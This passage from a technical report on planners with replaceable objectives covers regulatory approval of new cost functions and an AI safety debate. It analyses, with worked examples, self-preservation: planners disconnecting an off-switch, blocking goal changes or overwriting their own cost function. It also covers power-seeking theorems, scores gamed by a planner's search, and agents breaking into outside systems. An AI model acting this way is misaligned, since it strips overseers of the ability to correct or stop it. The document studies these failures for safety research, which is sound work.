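If 299 objectives drawn at random from the family all pass, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the family would fail the same test. But operators do not choose at random, and the few objectives that fail might include the setting they use most. Random sampling also covers the middle of the range better than the extremes. Engineers should therefore also test the expected settings, the extremes, and the combinations that a search program finds bring the machine closest to its limits.

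An approved range limits what operators can ask for, but the machine may still miss its target. In Shi and Jones's example, the controller may relax a house's temperature limits from 21–25 °C to 20–26 °C at most. The house could still fall below 20 °C on a very cold day because the planner treats the limits as soft constraints. The reviewer therefore has to set separate limits on the results.

Approving each system separately can also miss a change's effects on other systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, describes a hypothetical hospital in which one AI system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another. An approved update to the scores could make the alarms less reliable even though nobody had changed the alarm system. Similarly, a new target temperature for a server floor could push the building's chillers outside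 the conditions in which engineers tested them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include some systems used in recruitment and critical infrastructure, and some safety components of regulated products. The provider, usually the developer, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

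*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems classified through product law under Annex I. It did not change the definition of a substantial modification.

Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change made after the system is on the market or in service is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The definition refers to changes to the AI system and does not mention weights, so a new cost function can count even if the weights stay the same. A cost function that gives the system a job outside its assessed purpose should count, but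 a target within a range that the provider planned for and assessed should not.

The text does not settle the cases in between. CERRE discusses an employer who changes the scoring weights of a recruitment system through the vendor's settings page. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and CERRE asks for official guidance on whether it is a substantial modification. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

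Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn in service, under which changes that the provider determined in advance are not substantial modifications. A planner with fixed weights does not continue to learn, so this exception does not obviously apply to it. However, the general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw, so the result is much the same. Providers therefore have a reason to include a wide range of objectives in the first assessment, though they then have to show that the whole range meets the requirements.

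Anyone other than the original provider who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must normally give the new one technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. CERRE points out that, under the EU's general product guidance, a new assessment need not repeat tests of aspects that the modification does not affect. Applying this to a new objective still requires working out which aspects the objective affects.

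Many planners will fall outside these rules. Under the amendment, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that only saves energy in an ordinary office is therefore unlikely to be high-risk. Most high-risk systems in service before the new dates are also exempt until their designs change significantly. Article 3 does not define a significant design change, so it is unclear whether a new cost function could end that exemption.

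### The EU Machinery Regulation

Most robot arms and other industrial machines come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, according to cecheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Since the 2026 amendment, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. The Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, but these need not reflect Article 43(4) of the AI Act.

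The Machinery Regulation separately defines a substantial modification as a change made "by physical or digital means" that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

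A new cost function is a digital change, so it can be a substantial modification even if the controller's weights stay the same. If a factory gives a robot arm a cost function that rewards speed, and the faster arm needs a new light barrier connected to its safety controller, the modification is probably substantial. A cost function that only changes the order in which the arm stacks boxes behind its existing fence probably doesn't qualify. The text does not make clear whether a new constraint in the planner, or a learned safety filter, would be a "protective device". Taylor Wessing's *new rules for machinery products* (2023) explains that whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

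### Change control plans for medical devices

US law has a more developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

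The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled device software, finalized in December 2024, recommends that a change plan have three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second, the modification protocol, sets out the data, tests, pass marks and update procedure. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The changes should keep the device within its intended use.

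For an insulin pump that uses a learned model to plan doses, such a plan could describe a new penalty on low blood sugar, its range of weights, and the tests that each version must pass. Without a plan, a manufacturer generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a new cost function could easily do that. A patient who selects another blood-sugar target from the authorised range is using the device as authorised. The guidance deals mainly with changes such as retraining and new kinds of input, so a manufacturer would have to agree with the FDA on how precisely the plan should describe a family of cost functions.

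| Rules | Does a new cost function with unchanged weights count as a modification? | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if unforeseen and it affects compliance or the intended purpose | Changes of weighting through the vendor's own settings |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, if unforeseen, more dangerous and in need of the specified protective measures | Whether constraints and filters in software are protective devices |
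| FDA rules for medical devices | Often, unless it is an authorised setting; a change control plan can approve it in advance | How precisely a plan must describe a family of cost functions |

### A checklist for the reviewer

The law sets minimum requirements, but for many planners none of them specifically covers new objectives. An organisation can still sort changes by risk and decide in advance who may make them.

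| Change | Who may make it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| A value within the tested range, or a tested optional constraint | Operator | Automatic check of the range and of the machine's current state |
| A value outside the range, or a new cost term | Engineer, with approval from a second person | Tests of the new objective and an update of the approved range |
| An urgent restriction because of a hazard | Operator or safety officer | A check that the machine can stop or leave safely; full review afterwards |
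| Removal of a safety constraint, or a change to the filter, model weights or error margins | Nobody during operation | A new safety assessment, and a legal one where required |

Before approving a change, the reviewer should check the following points.

1. **Permissions.** The software enforces the roles in the table, and nobody can approve their own request. This also makes deliberate misuse harder.
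2. **Ranges.** Every target, weight and constraint has a unit, a minimum and a maximum. The tests covered combinations of settings as well as each setting alone. The software refuses other requests and tells the operator why.
3. **Tests.** Engineers have compared the states and actions in the new plans with those in earlier tests, and have run new tests where they differ. The results include real outcomes, such as energy, money, near misses and complaints. They also cover other systems that depend on this one.
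4. **Logging.** For each request, including refused ones, the log stores the old and new objectives in full, who asked and who approved, the time and the state of the machine. It also records the versions of the model, planner, filter and margins, so that an investigator can reproduce the decision. During operation it records predicted and actual results side by side.
5. **Reversal.** Engineers have practised returning to the previous objective from the states that the new one produces. Someone has the authority to order the return, and written thresholds define when they must do so. Temporary changes expire automatically, but only once the machine is in a state where the old objective is safe.

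## Judging whether a replaceable objective makes a controller safer

The approval rules in the previous section are based on the assumption that a replaceable objective is worth having as long as people manage it well. Some researchers go further and regard explicit objectives as the main reason to expect planning systems to be safe. Others reply that an explicit objective only moves the hard part of the problem into the cost function, or that it creates new dangers. The dispute is mostly about systems far more capable than today's planners, but experiments with today's planners are already relevant to parts of it.

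### LeCun's case for objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun proposed a planning architecture for general AI in a 2022 position paper. It combines a world model with a two-part cost. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and does not change with training. The *critic* is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost, much like the terminal values in earlier sections. Another module adjusts the system to the current task. In later talks, LeCun called the approach *objective-driven AI* and separated the objective for the current task from *guardrail* objectives that apply to every task.

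The safety argument is that an objective-driven system acts only on plans selected by a search, so it will reject harmful plans if the costs penalize them heavily enough. A large language model instead generates text directly from its weights, which developers fine-tune to make harmful answers less likely. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk LeCun gave while at Meta, which calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than by fine-tuning. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs.

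Results from current planners support part of this argument. Nath and colleagues' cube-moving robot usually obeyed a height limit added after training, but that limit was a constraint with margins for error. If a guardrail is only another term in the cost, a large enough task cost can outweigh it. "Controllable by construction" therefore also requires, at least, that the guardrails be limits no task cost can outweigh and that the predictions they apply to be accurate.

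In 2026, LeCun's public comments on safety have mostly been about engineering. Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

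LeCun said at an event in Seoul on 12 October that better system architecture and safety engineering could contain the risk of losing control of AI, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026).

The remark about agents doing what they were asked fits the case for better sandboxes but raises a problem for explicit objectives. An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still break into another company's computers, because instructions can leave out a lot. A planner with an explicit cost function would have the same problem if nobody had included a penalty for breaking into computers.

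### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies this type of architecture, argues that the 2022 proposal doesn't answer the central question of what code to put in the intrinsic cost.

LeCun's paper suggested drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with terms that would make the system care about people. Byrnes expects the drives to work against human control. A machine penalized for a low battery has a reason to stop people unplugging it, and a curious machine has a reason to avoid confinement. Deleting these drives would not be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell also gives a capable planner reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on. Safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals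 useful.

The terms for caring about people took up only a few phrases in the paper, so Byrnes reconstructed how an engineer might build them:

1. Record video of the robot among people.
2. Pay people to rate the frames, for example by how happy and comfortable everyone looks.
3. Train a network to predict the ratings.
4. Freeze that network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

A planner would then look for scenes that the network rates highly. These might include people strapped to beds, full of heroin and thanking the machine, or a film of smiling faces with strange textures that happen to raise the network's output. The critic adds another source of error, because it has to score plans unlike any in its training, and the search favours the ones it overrates. This is the same selection effect as in model exploitation, but here the error is in the scoring, so perfect predictions of the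 physical world wouldn't fix it.

One reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive latent states instead of raw video, so it might be harder to fool with textures. Byrnes replied that the encoder would keep learning while the cost stayed frozen, so the meaning of the cost's inputs would gradually change.

Another answer is to penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar situations. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to stop the system from learning or inventing anything. Diffusion planners show a similar trade-off on a small scale. Preferring familiar trajectories reduced MOSAIC's wall collisions, but it can also rule out a safe route that no demonstrator took.

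LeCun's own answer is mostly about how fast AI develops. Also at the Seoul event, he said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity can't appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. On this view, engineers will improve guardrails as they improved aircraft, by finding and fixing faults.

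That works only if the faults appear while people can still correct them and a correction removes more than the one case that revealed the fault. Byrnes doubts the second condition, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on inputs that a search has chosen for their high scores, even when they can reproduce a failure. The evidence from Tian and colleagues' tests of planners is mixed. Bad plans were hard to detect before execution, but correcting the training data prevented most of the failures on one task. The researchers could make that correction because they used a simulator to identify which plans had failed, and no such simulator exists for judging whether people's lives have gone well.

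Byrnes sees the separation of parts as an advantage because engineers know which block of numbers is the world model, which is the critic, and how each changes during training. They can therefore attempt repairs that an undivided network doesn't allow. Another commenter warned against trusting the labels, since a component that is supposed only to predict may also come to encode preferences.

The hard-wired intrinsic cost in LeCun's design protects the guardrails from people who would remove them, but it also prevents people from correcting mistakes in them. Making the cost replaceable makes both changes possible. Earlier sections suggested a fixed failure set for harms that matter in every task and a replaceable cost for everything else. That works for collisions and spills, which engineers can define and test, but "care about people" has no agreed definition to hard-wire.

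### Retargeting a search inside a network

LeCun's architecture keeps the objective outside the learned weights from the start. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed a way to reach a similar position with networks that nobody designed like that. The proposal, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), is known by its subtitle, "Just Retarget the Search". It relies on *interpretability*, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent, and has three steps:

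1. Find the network's internal representation of the thing it ought to aim for, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the internal search process that turns goals into plans.
3. Set the input of that search to the representation from step 1.

The plan assumes that capable networks form concepts similar to human ones, which Wentworth calls *natural abstractions*, so that the target exists inside the network in a usable form. It also assumes that training produces a general search process that can accept different goals. A follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search*, compares this process to route-finding software, which can look for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle or from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and can use the shorter problem as a step in solving the longer one. Wentworth expects trained systems to contain a re-targetable search because a search that calls itself on subproblems has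 to accept many goals.

If both assumptions held, the method would remove the *inner alignment* problem, in which training produces a system that pursues something other than what the training rewarded. The *outer alignment* problem, choosing the right goal, would remain. Wentworth acknowledges this, and thinks that "user intention" is probably easier to express in a network's concepts than "human values". He does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. A planner with a hand-written external cost already has a goal that anyone can read and replace, which is what the method is supposed to provide. Both approaches face the question that Byrnes raises about LeCun's proposal.

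### Heuristics that belong to the old goal

The main objection to Wentworth's proposal is that no search can examine every plan, so it needs shortcuts, or *heuristics*, for choosing which plans to consider. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion that if a network considers ten plans, or even a million, most of its intelligence is in how it came up with them. Replacing the goal would then leave the system choosing well, but only among plans that suit the old goal.

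Another participant gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which combines a search that could accept a new goal with evaluations that estimate whether a position leads to a win. Suppose someone wants it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. The search still runs, but the evaluations no longer measure anything relevant, and the engine's tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. An engine specialised for the new goal would easily outperform it.

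Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance between two points never overestimates the length of the route between them, so it can guide a search towards any exit. A general method can also produce heuristics for a new goal by solving an easier version of the problem, such as the same maze without its walls. People seem to work this way. Wentworth listed the tasks one colleague had handled over a couple of years, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas. The colleague presumably had no special machinery for each task.

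The planners in this report contain both kinds of heuristic. A world model helps with any goal, but a learned terminal value helps with only one and can stop the planner from reaching another. Replacing the goal of a search inside a trained network would risk the same outcome, and the old value would be harder to set to zero because nobody would have labelled it. Shah eventually accepted that a trained system could have the kind of recursive search Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to depend mostly on abilities tuned to their training.

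A slow search for the right goal may be enough if re-targeted systems only have to perform adequately, but the lost efficiency may make them lose to competing systems that kept their specialised heuristics. One participant also suggested a more modest use of the same tools, in which engineers who could detect a search and read its target would stop training and start again if the target was wrong.

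### Searches and goals in maze and Sokoban networks

Whether trained networks contain such a search is partly an empirical matter, and researchers have looked inside small ones.

A group that included Alexander Turner studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The group found that eleven of the network's many channels tracked the position of the cheese. They could send the network towards other squares by changing the numbers in those channels, though not reliably. The channels represented only one of the network's goals, so editing them did not remove its habit of heading for the corner.

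This comes close to step 3 of Wentworth's plan, but the group didn't show that the policy they redirected searched over plans, and the new goal could only be another place. A user couldn't have told the network to avoid cheese-like objects or take the scenic route. The goal-conditioned policies in an earlier section accept the same narrow range of instructions without any editing of their internals.

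Sokoban is a better test of planning. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Thomas Bush and co-authors examined a network trained on it by trial and error, with no world model or planner built in. They could read from the network's internal activity, square by square, which way it would later move and push the boxes. The plan developed over several rounds of computation, in a way that resembled a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations. When they altered this activity, the network often carried out the altered plan, which is evidence that the plan guided its actions. Mohammad Taufeeque and co-authors later traced parts of the mechanism, including components that extend a path from one square to the next and others that discard weaker paths. They also found that the network treats each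 box separately and that each layer holds its own version of the plan.

So trained networks can search, at least small ones on puzzles that reward planning. There is much less evidence that their search can be re-targeted to a new goal. The interventions on the Sokoban network changed its plan but not its goal. Someone might move a destination by making the network register a marked square where there is none, but that amounts to editing the input image. Nobody has shown where in the network an instruction such as "keep the boxes apart" could be inserted. The network was trained on only one kind of goal, so nothing in training favored keeping that goal separate from the method of reaching it. Training on thousands of different tasks would favor that separation more, so Wentworth's expectation remains open for larger models.

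### Counting the objectives that favour staying on

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, link a danger to the ability to accept new goals, which the arguments so far treat as a safety feature, if it exists. They prove that a decision procedure that can be re-targeted in a certain sense will, for most settings of its parameters, pick from the larger of two sets of outcomes. Since a machine that stays on can usually reach more outcomes than one switched off, most settings favour staying on.

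Take a warehouse robot with four possible final outcomes. It can be shut down, or it can stay on and end up at dock A, B or C. Someone assigns the utilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 to these outcomes, and the robot brings about the one with the highest utility. Suppose shutdown gets the 10. Swapping that number with the utility of each dock in turn gives three new objectives:

| Objective | Shutdown | Dock A | Dock B | Dock C | Robot's choice |
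|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Shutdown |
| Swap with A | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Dock A |
| Swap with B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Dock B |
| Swap with C | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Dock C |

There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers. Shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, or three quarters. With 99 docks instead of three, staying on would be best in 99%.

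The theorem states this for any decision procedure. Let *A* be the smaller set of outcomes, *B* the larger one, and *p*(*B* | θ) the probability that the procedure with parameters θ picks an outcome from *B*. The *orbit* of θ is the set of all its rearrangements, like the 24 above. Suppose there are *n* rearrangements that each turn any choice of *A* into a choice of *B*, that stay within the permitted parameters, and that never produce the same result twice. Then in every orbit

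$$\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') > p(A\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(A\mid\theta') > p(B\mid\theta')\},$$

where # counts the members of a set. In the warehouse, *n* is 3.

The procedure doesn't have to be optimal, or even sensible. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and makes the video-game character Pac-Man run into a ghost if the number is 1 and survive if it is any of the other five. This procedure is re-targetable in their sense, but one that always makes Pac-Man die is not. The result also covers an agent that draws a few plans uniformly at random and executes the best of them, which is close to the random shooting described in the first section.

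In practice, how much a change of rewards can redirect an agent depends on the agent's ability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent in the first room can collect a key there or a sword a few rooms away. A capable agent stays in the first room if the key earns more reward, but leaves to get the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Agents trained with DQN, an older learning algorithm, never found their way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could send them elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better algorithms will tend to be more re-targetable, and they speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will train agents that seek power over people. They write that current agents are not dangerous in this way because these agents can't carry out such complex sequences of actions.

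### Whether the count applies to objectives that people choose

The three quarters in the warehouse example is a share of the possible arrangements of the four numbers. It would be a probability only if operators picked the objective by shuffling those numbers at random, which they don't. Most rearrangements of a real objective are absurd, such as one that gives a parcel at the bottom of a canal the value its owner placed on delivery.

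The theorem also applies only if the rearranged objectives are among the permitted ones. Suppose the robot's software accepts only objectives in which shutdown at the end of a shift has the highest utility. That leaves 6 of the 24 assignments, and the robot shuts down under all of them. The theorem then doesn't apply, because no permitted swap makes the robot stay on. An approved range of objectives, which the previous section recommended for other reasons, could have this effect if its designers considered shutdown.

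Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how far results of this type support the prediction that AI will soon threaten humanity. Showing that most objectives favour keeping options open does not show that a machine people build will take power from them. Staying switched on at the end of the day is far less serious than disempowering anyone. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases in which their result is not concerning, including systems whose aims match human interests. A mapping robot that avoids being switched off by accident halfway through a survey is doing what its users want.

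The worry remains even if we reject the counting argument, because the objectives people choose often require a working machine. A robot can't guard a warehouse until morning if it is switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee, which can't fetch it if it is dead. This reasoning doesn't depend on how common different objectives are, but it applies only if the planner can predict being switched off and has some way to prevent it.

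Turner has since criticized this line of work and regrets having spent thousands of hours on such theorems. In later writing, Turner says that an earlier version, about optimal policies, wrongly treated the training reward as the trained system's goal. In reinforcement learning, reward changes a policy's weights, and the finished policy may pursue something else or nothing in particular. Turner has a higher opinion of the 2022 theorem, which applies to systems that make decisions based on the outcomes they pursue.

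The retraction is less reassuring for the controllers in this report than it may seem. Unlike a policy whose goals have to be guessed, a planner with an external cost chooses actions by their predicted results under a known formula, which is the case the theorem describes best. These planners are harmless because their horizons are short, their actions are few and their world models don't represent the people who might switch them off.

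### Whether a planner would resist the change

A planner that can foresee being re-targeted might have a reason to prevent it, depending on how it treats future changes to its objective. Tom Everitt and co-authors analysed this in their work on *reward tampering*, in which a system influences its own reward function instead of doing its task.

Suppose the cart is at 0 with its goal at 2, and plans three steps ahead. After the first step, an operator will change the goal to −1. Instead of moving on its first step, the cart could disconnect its radio receiver, and the new goal would never arrive. The planners compared here differ only in whether they predict how the new goal would affect their own later moves, and in which cost they apply to the later steps.

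| Planner | Drive towards 2 | Disconnect first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | Positions 1, 2, 2; cost 1 | Positions 0, 1, 2; cost 5 | Drive |
| Predicts the change, scores every step by the present cost | Positions 1, 0, −1; cost 14 | Positions 0, 1, 2; cost 5 | Disconnect |
| Predicts the change, scores each step by the cost then in force | Positions 1, 0, −1; cost 2 | Positions 0, 1, 2; cost 5 | Drive |

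The planner in the first row assumes that it will carry out its whole plan, so it gains nothing by disconnecting, and it turns round when the new goal arrives. The planner in the second row predicts that it will drive away from 2 once its goal changes. That scores badly under its current goal, so it protects that goal.

The planner in the third row accepts the operator's change because it minimises whatever cost function is in force at each step, and this makes it dangerous in other situations. Suppose the goal is at 5, no operator is involved, and the cart can spend its first step overwriting its cost function with zero. Driving towards 5 has a total cost of 16 + 9 + 4 = 29, while overwriting has a total cost of 25 + 0 + 0 = 25, so the cart overwrites the function and stops doing its task. The other two planners would not do this to lower their totals, because they score future steps with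 the present cost function.

Everitt and co-authors therefore favour judging plans by the present objective, and they show that ignoring later changes removes the incentive to resist them. Ordinary MPC happens to work this way. The planner applies one cost formula to all *H* steps, evaluates each action sequence as if it will be executed, and receives a new objective only when it next solves the problem. So resistance to a new cost function isn't a realistic concern for most of the controllers in this report.

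This protection is incomplete, however, because a cart that ignores changes to its objective may still act to prevent a shutdown. When someone cuts the power, the cart's commands stop having any effect, and a world model trained on logs that include such events can learn to predict this. Suppose an operator will cut the power after the first step unless the cart disconnects a remote switch. With the goal at 2 and three steps to plan, driving to 1 and stopping there when the power is cut has a cost of 3, while disconnecting the switch first has a cost of 5, so the cart leaves the switch connected. With six steps to plan, being stopped at 1 has a cost of 6 and disconnecting the switch has a cost of 5. The cart now disconnects the switch, although its goal and model are the same and only the planning horizon is longer.

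Learned values can introduce a similar effect. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid interruption, while others treat the interruptions as part of the environment and adapt to them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is in the first group because it estimates what would happen if the system always took its best action afterwards. An algorithm that learns from what actually happened after each interruption will undervalue the places where operators tend to step in.

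A planner that is indifferent to future changes in its objective makes no effort to keep them possible. It won't break the radio receiver on purpose, but it will go through water that would ruin the receiver if that is the shortest route. It may also start work that the next objective leaves half done. Designers can add a constraint that forbids damage to the receiver, but only if they foresee the risk.

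### Deferring because the objective may be wrong

A planner could also accept correction because it treats a person's intervention as information. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, shows when this happens. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The person knows better than the robot whether the action is good.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 70% and −10 with probability 30%. Acting is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Because waiting is worth the most, the robot has a reason not to disable the off switch.

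If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 7(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 7 − 10*q*. This exceeds the 4 from acting without asking only when *q* is below 30%. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting is worth 10(1 − *q*), so any chance of human error makes it better to act without asking. The incentive to defer comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty about what people want.

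A planner with an ordinary external cost treats the formula as exactly right until someone replaces it. Inverse reward design would add uncertainty about the objective, but it is slow to compute, and someone has to list the possible true objectives. If the list omits the real one, the robot can become confident in a wrong objective and stop deferring to people. Planning without considering later changes to the objective is cruder but needs no theory of what people want, so it suits simple machines better. The case for uncertainty is stronger for a system that has to act for a long time between instructions and whose mistakes people might notice too late.

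### Harmful objectives

Everything so far assumes that the person who replaces the objective means well. A world model predicts the results of actions without rating them as good or bad, so a planner can use it with a harmful cost function as easily as with a useful one. For example, reversing the sign of the cost that made Sobal and colleagues' planner flee a pursuer would make it chase instead.

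A policy trained for one task is slightly protected against misuse, because repurposing it takes data, computing power and some skill. A language model trained to refuse harmful requests has stronger protection, because the refusals are in the same weights as the abilities and an attacker has to work around them or train them away. Planners with external costs lack this protection by design. Their objective is a readable formula that can be changed without retraining, so a safety officer can correct the machine within one time step, and an intruder can redirect it just as easily.

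A safety filter with a fixed failure set limits the damage an attacker can do, but only for harms in that set and only while the attacker can't edit it. For example, a collision filter won't stop a drone from filming through a bedroom window. Gaps in the training data also offer some accidental protection, because a planner performs badly in situations its model wasn't trained on. This protection is unreliable, since an intruder's objective may only require behavior that the training data covers.

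Protecting a deployed machine therefore depends on controlling who can change its objective and filter, as the permissions in the previous section do. Those permissions don't apply to copies, so anyone who downloads a world model's weights can attach any cost function and leave out the guardrails. As such models get better at predicting unfamiliar situations, giving one a new purpose takes less work beyond writing a formula or supplying a picture of the goal. Turner, after years of work on machines that might seize power for their own ends, estimated in 2024 that most of the remaining risk came from people misusing AI.
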